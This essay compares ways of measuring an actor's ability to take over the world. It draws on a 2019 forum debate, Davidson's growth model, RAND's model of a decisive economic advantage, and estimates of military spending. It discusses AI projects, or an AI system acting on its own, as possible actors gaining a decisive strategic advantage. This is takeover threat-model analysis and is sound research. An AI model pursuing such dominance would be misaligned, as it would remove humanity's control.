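# Economic output, spending or military capacity: how to measure an actor's ability to take over the world

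## What a measure of the ability to take over the world has to do

A measure of the ability to take over the world shows how close an actor, such as a state, a company or an AI system, is to being able to gain lasting control over everyone else. The usual candidates are the actor's share of world output or spending and its military capacity. Some writers prefer to count how many years the actor's technology is ahead of its rivals', and others doubt that any single number is enough. Nobody has ever taken over the world, so no measure can be checked against past cases. People who argue about whether an AI company might one day do so often disagree first about which measure to use.

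### An exchange from 2019

One such disagreement took place on the forum LessWrong. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) started from the common view that AI will spread through the economy like the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. He argued that even then there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to. He later withdrew his central argument, about how one project could build a big enough lead, but the dispute over measures does not depend on it.

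A commenter objected that the time an actor needs depends on how big it is at the start. Kokotajlo based his benchmark of a thirty-year lead on the largest countries, which are already not so far from the size of the world economy. AI projects were much smaller. A billion dollars a year, roughly what the AI company DeepMind was then losing for its owner, was about 1/100,000 of world output. If the story starts with a project three doublings short of taking over, the commenter wrote, most of what needs explaining is how it grew "the other seventeen doublings".

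Kokotajlo answered that he did have large countries in mind, but that he thought a corporation or an AI system acting on its own could also take over the world. He said annual income was a poor measure of this ability because Hernán Cortés had landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and ruled the region three years later. The commenter agreed that income and the ability to take over are different, but said they are more closely related in the modern world because money buys so much. The commenter also said it was not clear that AI companies had a larger share of the world's military power than of its spending. Kokotajlo rejected military power as a measure too, at least if it is defined so that AI companies would have little of it. He reasoned that Cortés must have had more of something than all of Mexico did, and that this quantity must be able to grow or shrink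 by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) very quickly. He did not have a name for it, and he warned that he was not a historian and had not looked up his numbers.

Kokotajlo and the commenter also disagreed about which actors are worth measuring. The commenter argued that an actor nearly as large as the world can always take it over; for example, everybody on Earth except one person could do so tomorrow. The commenter's worry about AI was that an actor that starts out tiny might also be able to. Kokotajlo did not see why the worry had to be unique to AI, and thought it would be bad enough if AI let the United States do on a larger scale what Britain did in the nineteenth century.

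*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses the conquests at more length. In a comment beneath it, Kokotajlo named the researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano among the people he was answering. The threshold of one half comes from their view, as he summarised it, that an actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined and so must either start very large or outgrow everyone else for a while.

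### The quantities

A takeover here means that one actor gains lasting control over what the rest of the world can do, by force, politics or economic dominance, even if it governs nobody directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* refers to the capability that precedes a takeover, namely technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor can have this capability and never use it. Two actors might even have it at the same time, as another commenter on the 2019 post pointed out, much as the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other.

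Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value added within a country in a period, usually a year. Value added is what an organisation sells minus what it bought from others to make it. If a bakery pays 60 dollars for flour and electricity and sells the bread for 100 dollars, it adds 40 dollars. This avoids counting the flour twice. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDP. A company's value added, which can be much smaller than its sales, is the figure comparable with a country's GDP.

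Spending is the money an actor pays out in a year, whether it comes from income, borrowing or investors. In the 2019 exchange, both sides used "income" and "spending" interchangeably. That would hardly matter for a grocery chain, but it matters a lot for an AI laboratory that loses a billion dollars a year. Such a laboratory can spend heavily for years while earning next to nothing, so it ranks much higher by spending than by income.

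Military capacity is the armed force an actor can bring to bear, as distinct from the money it spends on force. They differ partly because GDP and spending are flows, measured per year, while warships, warheads, trained soldiers, computers and savings are stocks, measured on a given date. Newspapers mix the two when they compare a company's market value, which is a stock, with a country's GDP, which the country produces again the next year. Turning a flow into a stock takes time, so a rich country with a small army may be weak in a crisis that lasts six weeks and very strong in one that lasts six years. Stocks also depend on flows, because an army uses up fuel and ammunition, and a large stock of tanks is of little use once the supply of fuel stops.

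The other distinction is between shares and absolute amounts. If a project multiplies its spending by ten while world output also grows tenfold, its share of world output is unchanged and it is no closer to taking over the world. This distinction matters little when world output grows a few percent a year, but it matters a lot in the boom that the 2019 post assumed. Restating an objection to his argument, Kokotajlo described investors who were rich enough to fund the leading project in one year but would be poor by comparison three years later, because the rest of the economy had grown so much.

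### How many doublings

The number of doublings between two shares is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Going from 1/100,000 to one half is a factor of 50,000, or about 15.6 doublings. The commenter's three doublings plus "the other seventeen" make twenty, which is a factor of about a million. Seventeen is closer to the full 15.6 than to the 12.6 that remain after the first three. It may come from counting doublings of the project's spending rather than its share. If the rest of the world's spending stays the same, the project's spending has to double about 16.6 times to match it, one more than its share does, because the project's growth also increases the total.

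The correction barely weakens the commenter's argument. A project needs 15.6 doublings to reach half of world output, and 12.6 of them, about four fifths, come before it reaches one sixteenth. One sixteenth of world output in 2019 was more than 5 trillion dollars, which is more than any country except the United States and China produced that year. An account that starts with a project of that size therefore assumes most of the growth the commenter wanted explained.

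But this holds only if share of output is the right quantity to double. On Kokotajlo's view, an actor might go from negligible to dominant in the quantity that matters while its share of income barely changed.

### From an advantage to a probability

Whatever the quantity is, a measure needs some rule that turns an advantage into a chance of winning. Economists who study wars, lawsuits and lobbying use a contest function. If one side has strength *A* and the other has strength *B*, the probability that the first side wins is

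p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

The exponent *m* determines how much an advantage in strength affects the odds of winning. At *m* = 0, each side has an even chance regardless of strength. At *m* = 1, the odds equal the ratio of strengths, so a side twice as strong wins two times in three. As *m* rises, smaller advantages become decisive, until the stronger side almost always wins.

| Ratio of strengths | Chance of winning, m = ½ | m = 1 | m = 2 | Elo gap at m = 1 |
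|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% | 120 |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99% | 400 |
| 100 to 1 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% | 800 |

The last column gives the same information on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. An average club player might have 1,500 points and the world champion 2,800. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the stronger player should score about 91%, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The Elo gap is proportional to the logarithm of the odds given by the contest function, so a tenfold advantage in strength is worth 400 points if m = 1 and 800 points if m = 2.

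Suppose an actor with a share *s* of the world's strength faces the rest of the world, united. At m = 1, its chance of winning is *s*. If spending measured strength, the billion-dollar project of 2019 would have had one chance in 100,000. In Elo terms, it would have been 2,000 points below the rest of the world, compared with the 1,300 points between the club player and the champion. At m = 2, its chance falls to about one in ten billion. An actor with half of the world's strength has even odds for any *m* above zero, so the half in the doubling arithmetic is the point where a takeover attempt is as likely to succeed as to fail. For a 90% chance, the actor needs 90% of the world's strength at m = 1, or 75% at m = 2.

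The rest of the world may not unite. Kokotajlo remarked in the 2019 discussion that the second to tenth strongest states could gang up on the strongest and beat it, but that they do not normally do so. Suppose an actor has a tenth of the world's strength and nine equal rivals hold the rest. It fights them one at a time, absorbing the whole strength of each loser and suffering no losses of its own. At m = 1, the formula gives it a 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × 9/10 = 1/10 chance of winning all nine contests, the same as against a united world. At m = 2, its chance is about 30% if it fights them one by one, against 1.2% if they unite. No conqueror absorbs its victims that smoothly, so 30% is too high. Still, where advantages are decisive, the outcome depends heavily on whether the others combine, which can't be determined by measuring the actor alone.

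Kokotajlo's 2019 post rated states on the Elo scale. He put the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, giving them a 15% chance of victory. He also put Germany in 1939 about 400 points above Poland, and Poland at least 400 above Luxembourg. Germany was therefore at least 800 points above Luxembourg, which means odds of 100 to 1 or better, an uncontroversial result.

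The inference works because both the contest function and the Elo scale assume that strength is a single number that ranks actors the same way whoever they fight. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X must beat Z by a wider margin than either. This is a strong assumption about war. After 1805 Britain could beat any fleet Napoleon sent to sea, and Napoleon could beat any army Britain could land in central Europe, so a single rating for each would have been wrong either at sea or on land. The value of a capability can also depend on what else an actor has. One reader of the 2019 post imagined strategic software that was worth 1,000 Elo points to any of three nuclear powers. The same program would be worth nothing to a company without an arsenal, so it has no fixed strength that can be added to its owner's. The simple form of the function also cannot represent a draw or a war that ruins both sides.

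Chess federations calculate Elo ratings from the results of games, and a serious player has played hundreds. But Kokotajlo's ratings for 1939 and 1941 were impressions he formed knowing how the war went. Elo is a convenient scale for recording how strong an actor is, but estimating that strength requires something observable before the contest, such as output or arms.

### Four tests

A useful measure must first of all predict who prevails. Since there are no takeovers to predict, the evidence has to come from smaller contests, such as wars between states, conquests and perhaps struggles between companies. A measure might pick the stronger side correctly and still badly misjudge how much a tenfold advantage is worth, and in a risk assessment that error could be the difference between one chance in ten and one in a hundred. A takeover also requires lasting control, which a measure that predicts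 the outcomes of battles may not predict well. A reader of the 2019 post brought up the American invasion of Afghanistan, where the invader had every material advantage and still suffered what he called a political defeat.

The measure also has to apply the same rules to states and companies. That rules out, for example, comparing a company's total sales with a country's GDP, because the sales include everything the company bought from its suppliers. It does not rule out a measure that gives companies low scores. Kokotajlo set military power aside because he did not want a measure on which AI companies score low, and that reason deserves some suspicion. If companies in fact cannot take over the world, a low score is correct, and rejecting the measure for that reason means choosing a measure by the result it gives.

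A measure also has to be available in time to act on. A warning is useful only before the point of no return, after which others can no longer prevent the takeover. Statistical offices publish GDP some weeks after the quarter it describes and revise it for years, and a privately held company may publish very little. Such delays are tolerable when the quantity changes by a few percent a year, but much less so if Kokotajlo was right that the quantity behind takeovers can change by orders of magnitude quickly.

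Finally, a measure should count only what the actor commands. In the commenter's example, everybody on Earth minus one person has practically all the world's income and all its weapons. That group scores close to 100% by either measure, yet nobody worries that it will take over, because nobody can direct it as a single actor. Similarly, it felt odd to Kokotajlo to call the world economy a project with a decisive strategic advantage, since almost everyone belongs to it and no small group controls it. Countries have the same problem to a lesser degree. Most of what their people produce goes on feeding, housing and looking after those people, and a government can redirect only some of it. The commenter had this in mind when asking whether a country that grew fast through AI would have to put all its resources into AI. An AI system acting on its own, which Kokotajlo counted among the possible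 actors, is harder to measure. It has no legal property or budget, so an accountant would record its resources as zero, however many people or machines it could get to act for it.

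## The case for economic output and spending

In a market economy, an actor that wants to take over the world usually has to buy the means to do it, so output and spending are natural measures of its ability. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers whose view Kokotajlo was answering, made the most direct argument for these measures in the comments on the 2019 post.

### The argument from prices

Kokotajlo's post included a simple model of how a lead builds up. Research projects produce innovations at different rates, and each project can publish an innovation or keep it secret. Every project can use all published innovations plus its own secrets, so the project with the most secrets can use the most innovations, even if all the others together innovate faster. If it also adds secrets fastest, its lead over the second-best project keeps growing.

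Christiano replied that companies pay to use each other's private innovations all the time. He also thought AI progress came mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, rather than from a few gifted people talking to each other. Kokotajlo asked whether one project might then have more computing power than the others and pull ahead for as long as its money lasted.

Christiano answered with an argument about prices. Suppose some bundle of inputs, such as chips and electricity, is about to let whoever holds most of it take over the world. Because the bundle is so valuable, many buyers will bid against each other until it accounts for a large part of world spending. Whoever holds most of it must by then be spending on the scale of the world economy, and Christiano thought such an actor would be a coalition of states rather than a project. A small project could hold most of the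 bundle only if its market price were far too low. He did not rule that out, but he thought anyone who expects it should explain why the market would fail so badly.

Suppose the world spends 100 trillion dollars a year, 20% of it on the bundle. Half the bundle then costs 10 trillion dollars a year, and a project with a billion dollars can buy one part in 20,000 of the bundle. But if the world spends only 0.1% of its money on the bundle, half of it costs 50 billion dollars, which a very large company could afford. So the argument works only if the price rises before somebody buys most of the supply. It also doesn't show that the threshold is half of world spending, since even in the first case the buyer needs only 10%.

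Kokotajlo clarified that he had meant more computing power than any single rival, not more than all of them together. He believed DeepMind had the largest computing budget of any AI project at the time, and that budget was a tiny fraction of the world's total. Christiano had already argued that if being the largest single buyer is enough, economies of scale must be enormous, and investors are missing a huge opportunity by spreading their money over many projects. He counted that as a gigantic market failure too.

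The argument is weakest for inputs that nobody can bid for. An algorithm that no outsider has heard of has no market price. Christiano made a similar concession, that if a few people's insights still drove progress once AI dominated the economy, a well-coordinated cartel of those people could have a decisive strategic advantage. Prices can also fail to reflect the strategic value of things that are openly for sale. Buyers can bid only what they own or can borrow. Those who would pay to prevent a takeover would each prefer that somebody else paid, so together they may bid too little. An actor that bought its chips before the others saw their value may also hold a large stock while spending little.

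### Hoarding or selling

Christiano also argued that a project cannot stay ahead for long by keeping its technology to itself. Companies sell access to their inventions and use the money to develop more. A company that refuses to sell has less money for computers than rivals who do, so it falls behind. Ambitious AI projects could ignore this in 2019 because they had little of value to sell. Once their technology was valuable, Christiano expected the projects that traded to grow radically faster. If its technology wasn't leaked or stolen, a project that was much more productive than everyone else could take over the world just by selling products. If he is right, a future world power has to grow through every intermediate size, and observers can track its rise by its revenue.

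Kokotajlo thought this was true only in the long run. Investors and parent companies had already supported unprofitable AI projects for years, and he expected plenty of people to be willing to fund a laboratory that seemed a few years from human-level AI. Armed forces routinely keep their technology secret, and companies in competitive industries sometimes do too. He also doubted that a company could come to dominate the world through sales alone. He thought it would attract too much attention long before then, and governments would tax or nationalise it or competitors would copy it.

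Another commenter, Wei Dai, was unsure that even Google could keep up a policy of hoarding. Dai expected at least 10% of world output to go into AI research during the boom that the post assumed, and thought no company could invest on that scale without earning profits soon. Dai suggested that a company could instead sell AI services while keeping the technology behind them secret, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo liked the idea. Such a company's revenue would reflect its growth but not the size of its technological lead.

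Kokotajlo thought a government could avoid the problem of investors falling behind in a boom. It could tax the whole economy and give the money to a project that kept everything secret, so that the project's budget grew as fast as the economy. Christiano did not dispute this, and agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as growth sped up. They still disagreed about companies. The example of the tax-funded project supports the argument from prices, because the state behind it already controls a large share of world spending. Kokotajlo's point about investors counts against income as the measure but not against spending, since a project that keeps everything secret still has to pay for its computers.

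### One country outgrowing the rest

Christiano's arguments imply that a takeover needs a large share of the world economy. Tom Davidson goes further in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues, with many reservations, that a large enough share would be sufficient. He asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

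The argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines here as AI and robots that can do people's mental and physical work. A country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers today, but with AGI it could do so by building more computers and robots. These would produce more output, which would pay for more of them. Davidson expects this loop to make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

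He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. Differentiating gives a growth rate of kY, so a country that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Take one bloc with an output of 60 and another with 40, and let k be 0.0005. The larger bloc starts by growing 3% a year and the smaller one 2%.

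| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

If both blocs grew exponentially at the same rate, the larger one's share would be 60% in every row. Under the equation, its share rises slowly for twenty years and then rapidly. The equation makes its output infinite four months after the last row, so growth must hit some physical limit and the equation must fail before then.

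The two blocs can be thought of as moving along the same growth curve, one some years behind the other. Davidson calculates that a country whose output is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3% a year. If the gap stays at 14 years while growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, with 128 times its rival's output. Davidson thinks output could eventually double in weeks.

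### Four objections

The equation ignores trade and assumes that each country lives entirely off its own output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest trade with each other, they form the larger bloc and outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country has to start with more than half of world output. He doubts that the United States could reach that share by trading with the others one at a time. Its share would shrink towards zero if talks broke down, so it would bargain from a weak position, and the obvious compromise is a deal that leaves everybody's share unchanged.

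Davidson thinks AI might raise a country's share of world output above one half. Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's, and an eightfold gain on the rest of the world would make the ratio 8 to 3, or about 70% of the total. The same gain would give China two thirds. But Britain took four centuries to reach 8%, so its history is weak evidence that a country can go from a quarter to more than half in a short time. Davidson adds that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. But nobody commands that bloc, so its share overstates what any government in it could do.

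A bloc that barely crosses the threshold also pulls ahead slowly. With the same k, a bloc that starts with 51% of output has only 56% in year 33, while one that starts with 60% has 98% by then. A bare majority becomes dominant only if growth continues much further before it reaches its limits.

The objection about self-sufficiency is that output consists of many different things, and no country makes all the ones it needs. The most advanced chip factories, for example, depend on machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and if the United States stopped trading it would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a break in trade hurts both sides. If everyone's output falls to a third, the leader still has the same share. The leader could also loosen its trade ties gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms. If output later doubles every year or every week, the leader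 soon makes up the loss.

This answer assumes that both sides lose about the same share of their output. A leader with 60% of output keeps its majority only if its output shrinks by a factor less than 1.5 times the factor for the others. If its output drops to a third of its former level while theirs drops to two thirds, its share falls to 43%. The effect also depends on when the break happens. In the equation, a country that loses two thirds of its output must wait three times as long for growth to explode. In year 30 of the example, this lengthens the wait from about three years to ten, so the delay is trivial only when growth is already much faster than that.

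Davidson is most convinced by the objection that technology spreads. Other countries can copy what the leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. He cites the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved on American training methods. The American company OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to imitate just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Buyers can also take apart a robot or a phone to see how it works. To stop this copying, a government would have to ban its own companies from making many profitable sales, leaving the country poorer for the sake of a larger share of world output. Each sale benefits the seller but reduces the national lead, which harms the rest of the country.

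There is also reason to expect the new industries to grow up abroad, because American AI would supply mental work but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI systems directing German workers in German factories to build robots, which then build more robots in Germany. He concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. He sees two ways this might happen. A small group might seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Or the United States and its allies might shut authoritarian countries out by extending their current controls on chip exports. He is less sure about this than about anything else in the essay.

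In a discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo argued that Davidson worried too much about other countries copying the leader's technology. If AI makes one country progress a hundred times faster than normal, he said, human engineers elsewhere will still need months or years to take a product apart and learn to make it, and by then it will be obsolete. Davidson answered that other countries would have good AI of their own, perhaps six months behind, and could use it to copy faster. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lag would be far too long at that pace. They disagreed mainly about how good the followers' AI would be during the catch-up period. If Kokotajlo is right, the threshold of one half matters much less, because a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, though he said this would require the others not to attack or blockade it.

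The last objection Davidson considers is that forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else sets a precedent for the bloc itself to split. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of output form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that some might take the risk, and that AI might help members make binding promises not to split. He finds it more convincing that a bloc with a shared ideology, such as democracy, has less reason to divide again, and that within a single country the government can stop a faction from breaking away.

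Even a successful leader might not keep its position, because growth must end somewhere and the others can catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by taking unclaimed resources in space while it is ahead. Space has far more energy to offer, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If each country took these resources in proportion to its output, a leader with 90% of output would get 90% of them. An appendix applies the argument to a single company and concludes that the company's success is less likely but still plausible.

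### RAND's model

In Davidson's equation, size produces faster growth. A model from the research organisation RAND has no such rule, but a lead in technology can still grow into a lead in everything else. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), which presents the model, defines its title phrase as a situation in which the leader's advantage reinforces itself and the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time. The model tracks the gaps between two blocs in four quantities: the quality of their AI and other technology, how widely they have deployed AI, how much computing hardware they have, and how much other capital they have.

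Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so that they add up. When investors respond quickly, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. When they respond slowly, capital takes time to catch up and the income gap opens later. Once the leader's head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the two main gaps change each year as follows:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

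change in deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close, for instance because the follower copies the leader. If λ is −0.14, the gap halves about every five years. β is how much a country's AI improves through use, and ρ is how much the country's use of AI grows as the AI improves.

If λx is positive, a lead can reinforce itself because better AI helps its owner build still better AI, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. If λx is negative, the gaps can still grow when β × ρ is larger than λx × λz. In that case, use improves the technology and better technology increases use faster than the follower can copy. Suppose both λs are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps close. If both are 0.3, the gaps eventually grow by 10% a year, even though the follower copies just as fast as in the first case.

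The third way is through spending on hardware. When chips and data centres are scarce, they limit how much AI any country can deploy, but the leader has a higher income and can spend more on hardware. The leader can then run more AI, learn more from using it and earn still more, while the follower stays short of chips.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn values, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs converged. In about half, the leader had at least a hundred times the follower's income within twenty years. In the rest, the gap grew slowly, and the leader was on average only 30% richer after twenty years. Longer head starts hardly changed how often the blocs diverged but made extreme results more common. With a 3-month head start and slow investment, 39% of runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 62% with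 a 24-month head start and fast investment.

These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew his values, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which meant that about five in eight runs assumed an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an explosion. Nearly four fifths of the runs with an explosion reached the gap, compared with about one in eighteen of those without. Of the 82 runs that reached it without an explosion, 80 did so through investment in hardware. The upper limit of 0.50 is a guess, since Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the extra speed in software progress would survive copying. The model therefore gives good reason to expect extreme dominance if AI strongly accelerates its own development, and much weaker reason otherwise.

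Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times as rich. His strongest package restricts advanced chips, supply chains and data centre construction. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of runs with one, and acting earlier worked better.

Davidson and Sytsma disagree about what to watch. For Davidson, the critical question is whether a country or bloc has more than half of world output. Sytsma's model has no such threshold, because whether a lead grows or fades depends on the strength of the feedback, not the size of the lead. He advises watching how fast each bloc deploys AI, how much it invests in hardware and how much it learns from use. Davidson also thinks a government would have to make a great effort to block the diffusion of technology, whereas in Sytsma's model the leader can pull away while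 its technology leaks at the usual rate, provided the other effects are stronger. They differ partly because Davidson's threshold depends on trade, and Sytsma does not model trade between the blocs.

They also measure slightly different things. Sytsma derives his gap from income per head, which matches the gap in total output only if the blocs have equal populations. If a country with 4% of the world's people, roughly the American share, were a hundred times as rich per head as everyone else, it would produce about 80% of world output. With the same income advantage, a country with a thousandth of the world's people would produce only about 9%.

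### What output leaves out

A government can direct only part of what its country produces, and that part varies widely. Sytsma assumes that a country might spend between 0.3% and 10% of its GDP a year on hardware for AI. The lower figure is close to the share the world was spending on cloud computing in 2025, about 410 billion dollars a year out of a world GDP of about 100 trillion. He describes the upper figure as a wartime level of effort, though the United States spent more than a third of its GDP on defence at the height of the Second World War.

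The two ends of Sytsma's range differ by a factor of 33, or about five doublings. A country that mobilises 10% of its output can therefore match the spending of one whose economy is 33 times as large but which mobilises 0.3%. In the example with blocs of 60 and 40, the smaller bloc spends more than three times as much as the larger one if it mobilises 5% and the larger one 1%, because the fivefold difference in mobilisation outweighs the 1.5-fold difference in output. Output limits what an actor can spend on gaining power, but the share the actor mobilises has to be estimated separately.

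GDP can also assign output to the wrong actor, because it counts production by location. In Davidson's example, robots built in German factories would count towards German GDP even if American companies owned the factories and ran them with their own AI. The figure would still have some meaning, because the German government could tax the factories. But if American companies came to own most of the world's factories, a possibility Davidson raises, America's share of world GDP would understate its power.

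A large share of output also does not amount to control. In year 33 of the example, the smaller bloc has only 2% of output, yet it produces nearly three times as much as it did at the start, and the equation does not imply that it must obey anyone. The larger bloc would still have to use its wealth to gain control, for example by buying what the others depend on or by arming itself. Sytsma states that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the power to coerce, and he leaves open how one might lead to the other.

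The smaller bloc might also start a war before it falls too far behind. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. If output measured strength in war, the contest function with m = 1 would give the smaller bloc a 40% chance of winning at the start, 31% after twenty years, 14% after thirty and 2% after thirty-three. If its leaders expect the larger bloc to dominate them eventually, they have a strong reason to fight while they still have a good chance of winning. An economic route to dominance could therefore cause a war even though it requires no aggression by the leader.

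Such a war could start even if the forecast were wrong, as long as the rivals believed it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that states could enter an all-out race if they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, with serious risks for the United States. They draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and propose to deter conflict over AI partly by making the AI industry more resilient.

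Nuclear weapons also raise a problem for the measure itself. In an exchange with Davidson about the essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States cannot dominate either country because both can threaten nuclear retaliation. He argued that before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist coercion depended heavily on the size of its economy, but that a secure nuclear arsenal breaks this link and more growth would not restore it.

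Davidson admitted that the essay had overlooked this. He replied that a country which had outgrown the rest of the world and settled space would control nearly all resources in the long run, even if a few nuclear states on Earth stayed independent. He also thought its technology would probably let it disarm them at some point, though he called this more speculative. Under the definition used here, the nuclear states would prevent a complete takeover as long as they could retaliate. Whether they kept that ability would depend on the weapons and defences the leader had built with its output.

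## The case for military capacity

People who prefer military capacity as the measure argue that wealth matters only while its owner or an ally can defend it. In August 1990, the Iraqi army overran Kuwait, one of the world's richest countries per head, in about two days. The Kuwaiti government still had large investments abroad and helped pay for the war that freed the country. But it kept those investments only because Iraqi soldiers could not reach London or New York, and the money was useful only because other states had armies ready to fight. Collin Meisel and colleagues open the Modern War Institute's *How do you actually measure military capability* by quoting RAND analysts who called military capability "the ultimate yardstick of national power".

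The same reasoning applies to Christiano's argument from prices. A company owns its computers and its bank balance because courts and police enforce its ownership. If it were about to buy most of the inputs it needed to take over the world, a government could forbid the sale, freeze the account or send soldiers to seize the goods. On this view, markets work only as long as whoever controls the armed forces lets them, so who rules ultimately depends on armed force.

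A poorer country can narrow a richer one's military advantage by devoting a larger share of its output to its military, as Ukraine has done. This weakens the argument for measuring output on the grounds that the richer side can buy the larger army. SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm, estimates that military spending in 2025 was 7.5% of GDP in Russia and 40% in Ukraine. These figures imply that Russia's economy was 12 times as large as Ukraine's, but its military spending was only 2.3 times as large. The real gap in military resources was smaller still, because SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor. By the end of 2025, nearly four years after the invasion, Russia had not conquered Ukraine.

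### Annual spending

SIPRI converts each country's military budget into dollars at market exchange rates. By this count, the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, or 2.5% of its GDP. The United States spent $954 billion, a third of the total, and China an estimated $336 billion. The United States therefore spent 2.8 times as much as China, down from 3.2 times in 2024.

Military spending is a small share of the world's output, so half of it is a much lower threshold than half of all output. If every other country kept its budget unchanged, the United States would reach half by spending a little over 6% of its GDP instead of 3.1%, and it spent more than that for much of the Cold War. The others would probably respond, and if they all doubled their budgets, the United States would need to spend more than 12%. NATO's members together already account for 55% of the world's military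 spending, but 32 governments control their forces.

A yearly budget can also change for reasons that have little to do with military strength. American spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine. Some spending data is secret or missing. Russia classified about 79% of its national defence budget in 2025, and SIPRI's totals leave out North Korea.

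### Military purchasing power

Market exchange rates are misleading when prices differ between countries. The Chinese army pays a sergeant about 7,300 yuan a month, roughly 1,000 dollars at the market rate, while the American army pays a new sergeant about 2,730 dollars. China can employ 2.7 sergeants for what the United States pays one. Purchasing-power parity corrects for this with an exchange rate at which the same sum buys the same amount in both countries.

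The usual parity rates compare the prices of everything in an economy, including haircuts and rent. In VoxEU's *Why military purchasing power parity matters*, the economist Peter Robertson explains how he constructs a rate for armed forces alone. He divides each military budget into personnel, operations and equipment. For personnel, he compares military wages, adjusted for skill. For operations, he compares general price levels, and for equipment, he compares equipment prices. The military rate is the average of these three comparisons, weighted by each category's share of the budget.

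In the 2025 figures, China's military spending at market rates is 336 billion dollars, or 35% of the American total. At Robertson's parity rate, each of those dollars buys about as much as 1.8 dollars would in the United States, so China's spending is worth roughly 600 billion, or 64% of the American total, according to the University of Western Australia's *European countries catching up to US on military spend* (2026).

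Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) argue in *Estimating China's Defense Spending* that estimates of this kind are too high. Robertson had earlier valued Chinese military labour at 1.2 yuan to the dollar, but sergeants' pay implies 2.7. Equipment matters more than labour in modern war, and adjusting for its price lowers the Chinese figure instead of raising it. World Bank data for 2017 put the parity rate for machinery and equipment at 9.3 yuan to the dollar, when the market rate was 6.8, so a yuan bought less equipment than the market rate suggests. Fravel and his colleagues also count the coast guard and veterans' benefits for both countries, since many estimates add such items only to the Chinese budget. They conclude that China spent the equivalent of 471 billion dollars in 2024, between 36% and 38% of comparable American spending. This is close to the ratio at market rates, because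 the wider definition raises the American total as well.

Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a university laboratory that works for the American armed forces, used its own index of military costs to estimate China's military budget for fiscal year 2020 at about 500 billion dollars, 66% of the American budget. The table below applies the contest function to the four estimates, as if spending measured strength and the two countries fought alone.

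| Method | Chinese spending as a share of American | American chance of winning, m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates, 2025 | 35% | 74% | 89% |
| Same kinds of spending on both sides, 2024 | about 37% | 73% | 88% |
| Military parity rate, 2025 | 64% | 61% | 71% |
| Military cost index, fiscal 2020 | 66% | 60% | 70% |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by less than one doubling, or about 110 Elo points at m = 1. That difference matters a great deal in planning for a war over Taiwan, but much less in judging whether an AI project as small as the one in the 2019 exchange could take over the world.

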